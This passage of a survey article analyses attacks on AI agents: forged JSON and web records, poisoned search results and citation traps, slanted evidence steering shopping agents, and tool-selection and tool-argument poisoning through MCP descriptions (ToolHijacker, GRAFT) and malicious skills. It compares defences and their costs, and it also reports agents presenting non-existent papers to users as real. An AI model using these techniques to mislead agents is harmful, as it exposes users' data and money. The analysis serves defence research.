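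For JSON, the choice of punctuation hardly mattered. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly ones and 38.8% with dollar signs instead. Whether the forged record was complete mattered much more. Across the six models, false fields that did not form a whole record succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time. Models seem to recognise a record by its overall shape, much as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that they recognise a speaker by style.

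Punctuation made more difference on web pages. The web agents that Choi and colleagues examined do not escape page text, so an attacker can copy the summary's real delimiters. Attacks on GPT-5.2 that did this reached a 100% success rate, compared with 20.0% to 53.3% for attacks that used imitation delimiters.

FPT IS argues that the model misunderstands nothing and only reads a structure that someone forged before it arrived. This is a fair description of the web attack but wrong about JSON. In the web attack, a false entry can look exactly like a real one, and a better reader might not be able to tell them apart. With JSON, the tool escapes the attacker's quotation marks and the record arrives intact. Any parser would read it correctly, so the model is misreading it. Better training could in principle correct that mistake, whereas the web agents need software that makes real entries distinguishable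 from false ones.

### Tests on a working agent

Misreading a record matters most when an agent acts on it. For their second experiment, Choi and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a test environment by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They switched the tools' output to JSON, which they consider more common in real agents, and wrote 108 data injections to supplement AgentDojo's 935 instruction injections. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 with no added defence.

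Data injection succeeded in 49.1% of attempts and instruction injection in 0.2%.

The size of this gap depends partly on the choice of attacks. The instruction injections were stock texts, which developers have had time to train against, while the data injections were new and built for the exact format of the tools' output. Attackers who tune their instructions to the target do better than 0.2%. Hofer and colleagues reached nearly 5% against GPT-5, although on a different set of tasks. Choi and colleagues also counted some attacks as successful if the false data appeared in the agent's final answer, so the 49.1% can include misleading reports as well as wrong actions. Even allowing generously for all this, data injection was far more effective, so a model's resistance to planted commands is a poor guide to its resistance to forged records.

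### What defences achieved and what they cost

Choi and colleagues then added existing defences to the same agent, along with a simple one that gives field names a random tag.

| Defence | What it does | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on GPT-5.2's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model judge whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
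| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable tag to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps untrusted data away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from and restricts its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Blocks tool calls that break a set policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between pieces of data | 0% |

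The defences that look for hostile instructions did little against data injections. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 through and referred the other 14 to a human, but it gave the right reason for only one. A reviewer who followed its explanations for the other 13 would have looked in the wrong place.

Planning ahead also helped only a little, since a forged account number can end up in a plan that was sound when the agent made it. Keeping untrusted data away from the main model worked better but had a similar gap. In CaMeL, a second model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it. This model sometimes took the wrong value from a forged record and passed it on. CaMeL's normal setting should have caught more of these errors. Choi and colleagues traced that setting's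 23.1% to a bug that dropped the label marking data as untrusted, and they reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The figure is therefore weak evidence against data-flow tracking as a design.

Strict tracking stopped every attack, but benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes correctly when nobody attacks it, fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. Losing more than half of the work the agent could otherwise do might be acceptable for an agent that makes payments, but hardly for a general assistant.

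Random field names reduce benign utility much less, leaving it at 83.3%. The defence applies the principle that protected ChatGPT Atlas. If the software calls a field "sender" plus six random characters, an attacker who writes plain "sender" has not forged the right field. The attacks that still succeeded mostly added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, an agent adding up a transaction history would include an extra transaction even though its field name was wrong. An adaptive attack, meaning one redesigned with knowledge of the defence, would presumably concentrate on such lists, so 28.7% may be too optimistic. Random field names also don't protect free-form text, which has no fields.

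Progent did slightly better than random names on security (22.2%) and slightly worse on utility (81.4%). It depends on someone or something writing a good policy for each task, which Choi and colleagues consider burdensome because an agent can use so many tools.

The traditional defense against injection is to strip suspicious punctuation from untrusted text. In the test on models alone, this cut attack success on JSON to 3% or less. But many characters can serve as false delimiters, so the filter had to remove a wide range of them, which damaged web addresses and file paths. The share of ordinary JSON questions answered correctly fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

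### What the attacker has to know

These results all assume that the attacker knows how the agent lays out its data. Choi and colleagues defend the assumption by listing how they obtained the format in 13 cases. In eight, the agent's software assembled the data on the user's own machine, so an attacker can install the same agent and inspect it. The researchers found the format in the agent's visible output or published source code, or by taking the program apart.

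In the other five cases, which included the email assistants and the records of tool calls, the format existed only on the company's servers, so the researchers had to jailbreak the model (talk it past its restrictions) until it revealed the format. They acknowledge that this is not guaranteed to work. FPT IS points out that a company's large and small models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from whichever model is easiest to jailbreak.

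The attacker may not need to copy the record format perfectly, since forged records with the wrong punctuation worked well on JSON. Keeping the format secret therefore offers modest protection at best, and the least for agents that run on the user's computer.

Guessing what the user will ask may be harder for the attacker. A forged maintainer's comment achieves little if the developer only wants a summary of the thread, and a false "Read More" button works only if the agent has some reason to read more. The 49.1% success rate applies to attacks paired with a suitable task, and an attacker who plants a forgery on a public page has to wait for an agent with such a task.

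### Responses since publication

According to FPT IS, the researchers reported the flaws to the companies in January 2026, about six months before they published. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers did not reply. Choi later told The Hacker News that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". FPT IS listed no known criminal use of the technique.

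In July 2026 the researchers repeated the false-button attack on Claude in Chrome with newer models. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection* that it still worked with Claude Opus 4.8, and FPT IS reports the same for Claude Sonnet 5. These were demonstrations rather than measurements of success rates, so they cannot show whether the attack had become harder.

Anthropic has since reported much lower rates of prompt injection overall. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Two extra layers of protection cut an attack success rate of 3.7% to zero. One layer scans incoming data for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. The scanner may do little against forged records, since they need not contain an instruction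 and Prompt Guard flagged none of the 108. The second layer is more promising because it could stop an unwanted purchase regardless of what misled the agent, if it can distinguish that purchase from one the user asked for.

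## False evidence and slanted presentation

An attacker can mislead an agent with an ordinary lie, like the stranger's claim about a supplier's bank, without giving the agent a command or forging a record. The agent's reasoning may be sound, but it starts from false or slanted material.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, call this Adversarial Environmental Injection. The attacker changes what the agent's tools return but cannot touch its instructions or its model. If $q$ is the user's question, $e$ is what the tools would normally report and $\mathcal{A}(q, e)$ is the agent's answer, the attacker looks for a change $\tau$ such that

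$$\mathcal{A}(q, \tau(e)) \neq \mathcal{A}(q, e)$$

This definition would also cover planted instructions, but the tests contain none. Zhan and colleagues built a test harness called POTEMKIN, which sits between an agent and its tools and alters the results the tools return. They ran more than 11,000 tasks, mostly on five models from 2024, and allowed each agent ten tool calls per task.

### Poisoned search results

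In one set of tests, the agent had to decide whether a factual claim was true, using a search tool that returned ten passages. The researchers replaced one, three or five of the passages with misleading text written by Google's Gemini models. They then measured how often the agent's verdict was wrong, leaving out cases where it declined to give one.

Without an attack, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. One bad passage in ten raised this to 40.2%, three to 55.8% and five to 57.9%, so an attacker gains little by dominating the results. But POTEMKIN puts the passages straight into the results, so these figures do not measure how hard it would be to get them there. On the open web, an attacker would have to get the passages to rank in search. Planting false documents in a private store is a different problem.

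Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most often, 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a formal academic style and 36.9% for rumour. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made models more resistant to overtly persuasive text.

They also report that agents rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") and 6.8% when it was confident ("results prove"). This finding is less reliable, because the percentages imply only about 15 true claims per model, and neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely to reject the cautious versions.

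### False trails

The other attack wastes an agent's effort. The agent had to review the literature on a topic by searching a collection of 9,878 real papers and following their references. The researchers added invented papers that cited one another in a circle. An agent that opened one and followed its references would find more invented papers, even if it didn't believe them.

GPT-4o entered the trap in 94.6% of runs, Qwen2.5-72B in 96.1%, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Once in the trap, these models used 45% to 73% of their lookups on invented papers. Llama-3-70B entered in only 5.6% of runs, but it hardly used the tools. It both opened a paper and followed a reference in only eight of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in seven of those.

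Zhan and colleagues overstate their results when they describe agents collapsing into "infinite loops". Agents revisited the fake papers repeatedly in only 0.9% of runs. In 30.6% they went round the loop once and stopped, and in 27.0% they accepted the fake papers without going round it at all. This last outcome may be the most harmful, because the agent confidently gives the user a reading list containing papers that do not exist.

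The researchers repeated both tests on newer models, with about 100 runs of each test per model.

| Model | Wrong verdicts with five of ten passages poisoned | Entered the citation trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The average rate of wrong verdicts fell from 58.4% to 42.5%. The average rate of entering the trap was 72.7%, about the same as for the four older models that used their tools.

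Zhan and colleagues say that resistance to one attack does not predict resistance to the other, and often increases vulnerability to it. They trained a statistical model to predict when one attack would succeed and tested it on the other. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the two attacks work for different reasons, but it does not show a trade-off between them, and the results for individual models suggest the opposite. Among the four older models that used their tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. Among the newer models, the two that best resisted poisoned passages also entered the fewest traps. Five models are too few to settle the matter. It is safer to conclude that a good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on the other, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows.

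### Framing, order and source labels

An attacker can also slant material without inventing any of it. Franklin and colleagues give the example of filling a page with phrases like "the industry-standard solution", which makes a summary of the page more likely to take the same tone. They also cite experiments in which including "more" or "less" in logically equivalent maths problems pushed models' answers towards whichever word was used. Models make better use of information at the beginning or end of a long input than in the middle, so an inconvenient fact placed in the middle can have little effect.

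Changing only the named author of a text can change how a model rates it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source affects how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when the source is unverified. In the same paper, models were more likely to adopt an error if it matched a wrong answer that was already plausible to them. An attacker who can guess the model's likely mistake therefore has an advantage over one who picks a falsehood at random.

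In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) misled an agent using only truthful fragments of evidence. Their system used three agents, all running on GPT-4.1-mini. One assembled fragments around a rumour, another arranged them as a series of social media posts, and the third checked the posts against the source records. In a case based on the Sydney café siege, the posts mentioned hostages and, separately, a count of 13 people. The agent reading them concluded that there were 13 hostages, which no post had established.

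Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of 14 models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. The arrangement made a large difference. For one event, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% with posts that a single agent wrote from one prompt. These figures measure belief without sufficient support, and such beliefs can still be true. But they show that checking each statement separately is not enough.

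### Repeated claims

Repeating a claim can also make it more credible. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people. Because the people were invented, the models had only the reports to go on. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
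|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% | 100% |

Llama responded to the number of outlets, since three copies from a single outlet had no effect. A note saying that the copies were one wire story had little effect on Llama or phi4, but it led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject every claim or give no verdict. Gemini accepted every claim when three outlets worded the story differently, and still accepted 36% when a note said those versions were rewrites of one story. Attributing the copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News did not raise acceptance of the false claims in any of the four models, and lowered it in phi4 from 90% to 55%.

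Prior knowledge gave some protection. When the lie contradicted an established fact, three copies of it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate only from 6% to 16%. Repetition is therefore most useful to an attacker on subjects that the model's training data barely covers, such as a new product or a small supplier.

### Five sources, three of them from one attacker

Bayes' rule shows how much confidence an agent can wrongly gain from repetition. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a phone charger is safe and has no initial view. It finds three reviews that call the charger safe and two that call it unsafe, and it assumes that each reviewer is right 80% of the time. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the charger is safe and $E_1$ to $E_5$ the reviews, together called $E$. If the reviewers' errors are independent, then

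$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{5} \frac{P(E_i \mid H)}{P(E_i \mid \neg H)}$$

A favourable review is four times as likely if the charger is safe than if it is unsafe (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so each favourable review multiplies the odds that it is safe by 4, and each unfavourable one divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, the agent gets odds of $1 \times 4^3 \div 4^2 = 4$, or an 80% probability that the charger is safe.

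Now suppose one person wrote all three favourable reviews. The agent should weigh them together, and its conclusion depends on what it assumes about their author.

| What the agent assumes about the favourable reviews | Their combined effect on the odds | Probability that the charger is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers | × 64 | 80% |
| One ordinary reviewer, repeated three times | × 4 | 20% |
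| One attacker who would praise any charger | × 1 | 6% |

The two honest reviews outweigh the attacker's if the agent knows who wrote each review. If it does not, the attacker outweighs them by writing three.

Sources can also be partly dependent, for instance when two reviewers have read the same press release. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution. If the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, then $k$ sources are worth

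$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5, and no number of additional ones could be worth more than 2.

Telling the agent to count each source only once is an obvious remedy, but it can make the agent's answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four models, using problems for which they could calculate the correct probability. The instruction is correct when the reports are exact copies. But when reports came from the same source and still erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases and ended up further from the correct answer than without it. The agent has to know how the reports are related, and although the prompt supplied that information in these tests, an attacker will not.

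Human fact-checkers leave the page and trace a repeated claim back to its origin, as *LaunderBench* (2026) notes. This is harder for software when someone has changed the wording. The text-matching program that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had rewritten. Asking several agents may not help either. When Hu and colleagues had five agents read the same misleading posts and vote, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, because all five relied on the same evidence.

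### What sways a shopping agent

Shopping makes these influences easy to measure, because researchers can change one detail of a listing and count how often the agent buys the product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES that displays eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories they generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions and randomly varying badges, prices, ratings and review counts. They then fitted a model in which each product $j$ has a score $U_j$, the sum of the effects of its features, and the agent chooses it with probability

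$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by about 2.9. An agent that would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time would buy it 24% of the time with the badge. The table shows the same calculation for other changes and models.

| Change to a product bought 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
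|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Position also affected the agents' choices, although it is no indication of quality. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised Claude's purchase rate about fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. But sellers cannot count on a particular bias lasting. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

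A shopper has good reason to prefer higher ratings and more reviews, but this preference also rewards sellers who fake them. With GPT-4.1 as the shopper, a seller could charge 67% more with an extra 0.1 stars, or 37% more with twice as many reviews, without losing sales.

Wording had smaller and less predictable effects. Allouah and colleagues asked another model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The rewritten products' market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

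Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence can add to the price an agent will accept. They gave an agent two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% of the price of a pair of headphones. On a coffee machine the same sentence was worth about 1.9%, so the model did take relevance into account. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" was worth 22.3% against a rival labelled "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although the two sentences mean the same thing.

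Claims of scarcity, which are common in marketing to people, had almost no effect in either study. Responses also varied widely between models. The expert recommendation was worth only 1.6% with Claude Sonnet, partly because that model reacts strongly to price. A seller who tailors a listing to one agent may therefore gain nothing with another.

### Who bears the cost

A shopper who is steered to a good product may lose nothing, while a competing seller loses a sale. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a benchmark that records harm to users, sellers and the platform separately. The researchers ran its 264 attack cases three times on each of four agents, for a total of 3,168 simulations. The agents were NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each tested with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

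Most of these attacks are planted instructions, so we can learn little about false evidence from their success rates, but how the harm is divided is still informative. Attacks placed in shop content succeeded about 50% of the time against users and 57% to 60% against sellers. Those aimed at users disrupted the requested task in only 19% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% for sellers, so a user who checks only that the shopping got done would miss many attacks. The figures for platforms, 46% to 48%, are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues labelled every shop-content attack on a user or seller as also harming the platform.

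In one small experiment, StakeBench added false promotional claims, but no command, to the picture of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi, the least popular of three pack sizes, and left the text unchanged. The agent then chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also gave the pack a low rating, the agent still chose it 23% of the time.

Another experiment tested whether agents notice conflicting evidence. A malicious review worked on GPT-5 in 56% of runs when its star rating matched its text, but in only 19% when the two disagreed. It worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86% of runs in both cases. GPT-5's sensitivity to the mismatch offers limited protection, because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating.

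### Persuasion or attack?

Sellers influenced choices through presentation long before AI agents existed. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes how the retailer Williams-Sonoma sold more of its existing bread maker after introducing a larger, more expensive one. The original product was unchanged, and few people would call this an attack. Retailers now continue this practice by editing their websites to appear in AI recommendations.

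Buecheler and colleagues separate acceptable from unacceptable content by whether it is truthful. This simple rule prohibits the false claims on the Pepsi picture, but it would permit the misleading posts about the Sydney siege, because every fragment in them was true. It would also permit one person to post three accurate reviews under three names, although the agent would then give that person's opinion three times the weight it deserves.

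Concealment may be a better test. A buyer can discount an enthusiastic description published under the seller's own name, but the three reviews work only if nobody knows that they have the same author. The posts about the siege also work only if the reader doesn't know that someone selected them to support a rumour.

Some claims pass both tests and still leave the user worse off. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is true and hides nothing, yet it could lead GPT-4o to pay a fifth more for the same headphones. A marketplace can hardly ban such a sentence the way it can ban fake reviewers, so the agent's developer has to correct the weakness.

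## Manipulating which tools and add-ons an agent uses

Outsiders write many of the tools that agents use. Agents choose tools by comparing their descriptions, much as shopping agents choose products, so whoever writes a tool's description can influence whether an agent uses the tool and how. Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued 284 attacks, and the largest group targets tools and their interfaces.

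### How an agent chooses a tool

An agent with a few tools can show its model every tool's description. Thousands of descriptions would take up too much of the context, so a search program makes a shortlist first. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe tool choice as retrieval followed by selection.

For retrieval, the search program turns the user's task $q$ and each tool description $d$ into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, often with cosine similarity:

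$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

The model receives the $k$ most similar descriptions, reads them alongside the task and selects one tool. It then fills in the tool's inputs, such as the name of a city.

As a toy example, suppose the vectors count words about weather, places and dates. A user's question, "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?", has one of each, so its vector is (1, 1, 1).

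| Tool description | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's tool: "Tells you if it will rain or shine in any town, today or tomorrow" | (2, 1, 2) | 0.96 |
| Official tool: "Daily weather forecasts from official data" | (2, 0, 1) | 0.77 |
| Calendar: "Lists your events for any date" | (0, 0, 1) | 0.58 |
| Currency converter: "Converts between currencies" | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

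If $k$ is 2, the model sees only the first two tools. The attacker's tool ranks first because its description resembles the questions people ask, while the official tool's description is about its data. Real search programs use much richer vectors learned from text, but they also rank a tool higher when its description resembles the task.

The model might still prefer official data, so the attacker also adds wording meant to make the model choose the attacker's tool, such as a claim that the tool gives the most complete answer to any weather question.

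### ToolHijacker

Shi and colleagues automated this two-part attack and called it ToolHijacker. Their attacker can publish a tool on an open platform but cannot see the other tools, the search program, the model or the users' requests, and cannot send test queries to the agent. The attacker therefore builds an imitation agent from other models and invented tools, and writes $m$ sample tasks for it (five in the main tests). The attack searches for the description $d$ that maximises

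$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the imitation agent picks the attacker's tool for task } q_i\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A language model writes the first part of the description, which targets retrieval, by summarising the sample tasks as things the tool can do. Another search produces the second part, which targets selection. Like TAP, this search has a language model keep rewriting the best versions so far, but it scores each version by how many sample tasks lead the imitation agent to select the tool. It stops when the agent selects the tool for every task. Shi and colleagues also built a gradient-based form of the attack, with broadly similar results.

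On MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 genuine tools, GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool 96.4% of the time. On ToolBench, which has 9,650 genuine tools, it chose the attacker's tool 85.1% of the time, and the single malicious description ranked in the top five in 95% of searches. The attack's success rate ranged from 78% to nearly 100% across the eight models tested. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

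When each part was tested alone on one task, the part written for retrieval always got the tool shortlisted, but GPT-4o chose the tool only 5% of the time. The part written for selection got the tool shortlisted 65% of the time and chosen 63% of the time, so the model chose it nearly every time it was shortlisted. Together the two parts succeeded 99% of the time. A plain order to output the tool's name succeeded only 4% of the time across MetaTool's tasks.

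Existing defences did little to stop the attack. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore commands that appear in data, but on MetaTool the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against StruQ and 96.7% against SecAlign, because the malicious descriptions contain no obvious command to ignore. Shi and colleagues also tried filters that flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. The better filter caught one of the seven malicious descriptions on MetaTool and none of the seven on ToolBench. Seven descriptions are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but they are written in fluent English about the tool's function, so such a filter has little to detect.

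### The Model Context Protocol

ToolHijacker depends on an outsider being able to get a tool into the agent's library. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes this realistic. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's developer kits a month.

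Anyone can run an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The server supplies each tool's name, description and input format, which the agent's software typically places in the system prompt alongside the developer's instructions. The server's operator can therefore add text to the system prompt, which models are trained to treat as more authoritative than an email.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's consent before the agent uses any tool. According to a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog, an agent's software might run a tool without asking the user if a trusted server has labelled it read-only. A false label from a trusted server could therefore remove the confirmation step, and someone still has to decide which servers to trust.

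### Four attacks through a tool

Kim and colleagues use the term "tool poisoning" for both malicious instructions in a tool's name or description and malicious code in the tool itself. The table distinguishes four attacks by their effect on a user who has connected an agent to the attacker's weather tool.

| Attack | What happens |
|---|---|
| Winning selection | The agent uses the attacker's tool instead of the official one, so the attacker sees the question and supplies the answer |
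| Smuggling in an instruction | The description tells the agent to read a private file before it asks for a forecast |
| Altering another tool's inputs | The description states a false rule about email, and the agent adds the attacker's address when it uses a separate email tool |
| Changing the tool after approval | The user approves a harmless tool, and the server later changes its description or code |

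A weather tool's description can alter the inputs an agent gives an email tool, even if the agent never asks about the weather, because the description is already in the agent's context when it writes the email. *ToolTweak* (2025), which presents another attack on tool selection, reports that Beurer-Kellner and Fischer found this kind of influence between MCP tools in 2025 and showed that it could expose secrets and private messages.

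Security researchers call a change to a tool after its approval a "rug pull". An agent's software can partly guard against this by saving the approved description and asking the user to approve it again if the text changes. This check would miss a change to the code on the attacker's server if the description stayed the same. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that a server's list of tools no longer varies from one connection to the next. If servers comply, an attacker will find it harder to show a reviewer one list and a victim another, but the list can still change over time.

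### GRAFT and corrupted inputs

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, an attack that corrupts the inputs an agent gives a tool by rewriting the tool's description. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a project report, but the rewritten description of the file-reading tool leads the agent to request the user's private login key instead. The tool, which still works normally, then reads the file it was given.

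The attacker controls the tool's description and knows what inputs the tool takes. They can test drafts on their own agent, but cannot see the victim's requests or change the developer's instructions. In practice, an attacker could copy a popular tool and publish the copy with a poisoned description.

GRAFT develops the description in a loop:

1. A language model writes ten requests that a user might plausibly make of the tool.
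2. A program analyses the grammar of the original description to find the words most closely connected to the targeted input. It blanks them out, and the model fills the gaps so that the attacker's value reads like ordinary documentation. The process starts from several wordings of the description.
3. An agent tries the sample requests. The program records whether it chose the right tool and whether it used the attacker's value.
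4. The model reads these results, writes itself advice on what to change and revises the description. The third and fourth steps repeat until enough requests succeed.

The feedback shows which correction a failed attempt needs. If the agent kept the user's file, the description has to make the attacker's value seem more natural. If the agent switched to a different sensitive file, the framing already works and the description only has to be more exact.

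Dai and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the agent called the tool with the attacker's value and none of five scanners had flagged the description. Across six models, GRAFT averaged 93.8% on MCP Security Bench, 81.5% on MCP-SafetyBench and 63.8% on MCPTox. The first two have only 16 and 18 cases, so one case moves a model's score by about six points. MCPTox has 75 cases. Its requests state the value the user wants, such as a particular file, while requests in the other two leave the agent to work it out. Being specific therefore seems to give users a little protection.

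Newer models were not clearly safer. On MCPTox, GRAFT succeeded 62.7% of the time against both GPT-5.6-Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. By contrast, models have become much better at resisting stock commands planted in web pages and emails. The tests included no Claude or Gemini model, so they don't show whether every developer's models have this problem.

The table gives GRAFT's success rate against Qwen3.8-27B with different defences.

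| Defence | MCP Security Bench | MCP-SafetyBench | MCPTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Five scanners that check the description | 93.8% | 100% | 72.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 100% | 94.4% | 86.7% |
| Rerunning the agent without the user's request, to see if it makes the same call | 81.2% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| A model that checks tool inputs and results | 93.8% | 88.9% | 64.0% |
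| All of these together | 81.2% | 66.7% | 50.7% |

Dai and colleagues explain that these defences look for a command that conflicts with the user's request, whereas GRAFT presents the attacker's value as a fact about how the tool works. The value therefore appears justified when a model checks the call against the description. Stricter scanning risks flagging honest descriptions, which also contain many instructions (such as "Execute the SQL statement"). Dai and colleagues left out one well-known detector, DataSentinel, because it flagged between 85.5% and 100% of harmless descriptions.

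Limiting the length of descriptions helps against cruder attacks than GRAFT, whose descriptions average only 70 tokens. One rival method's success rate fell from 81.2% to 31% when its descriptions had to be short. Training worked better against GRAFT. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on examples of GRAFT's descriptions to prefer the correct call, which cut the attack's success rate from 84.4% to 37.8%. The training also lowered the model's score for choosing the correct tools when there was no attack, from 93.3% to 78.0%.

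### Skills and their registries

A skill is a reusable package of instructions and code that an agent uses for a particular kind of task, such as editing presentations. Its main file, SKILL.md, explains in ordinary language when and how to use the skill. Any accompanying scripts run on the user's machine with the user's permissions. *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that harmful content can be in the scripts, the instructions or the metadata that influences whether the agent selects the skill. A malicious skill can therefore combine a poisoned description with conventional malware.

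Public registries distribute skills much as app stores distribute apps, but often with little vetting. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that publishing on ClawHub, the largest registry, once required only a week-old GitHub account. Attackers exploited this in a campaign called ClawHavoc, which researchers disclosed in February 2026. One of its skills posed as a weather assistant and stole the keys that give programs access to online services. Koi Security audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious.

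Later, larger studies found much lower shares of malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two other registries. They ran 4,287 suspicious ones in isolated environments containing fake passwords and keys, to see whether the skills would steal them. When run, 762 of the skills behaved suspiciously, and two reviewers agreed that 157 were malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries and confirmed its findings by manual review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, scanned every skill on ClawHub on 20 April 2026, ran the 2,473 suspicious ones and reviewed the results by hand.

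| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

Zhao and colleagues' count is the best guide to how common malicious skills are on ClawHub, because it covers the whole registry and combines evidence from running the skills with human review. It also helps explain why Koi found a much higher share. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the malicious skills, and one, a ClawHavoc attacker, published 354 of them. ClawHub had grown more than twentyfold since Koi's audit, so one campaign's uploads made up a far smaller share of the registry.

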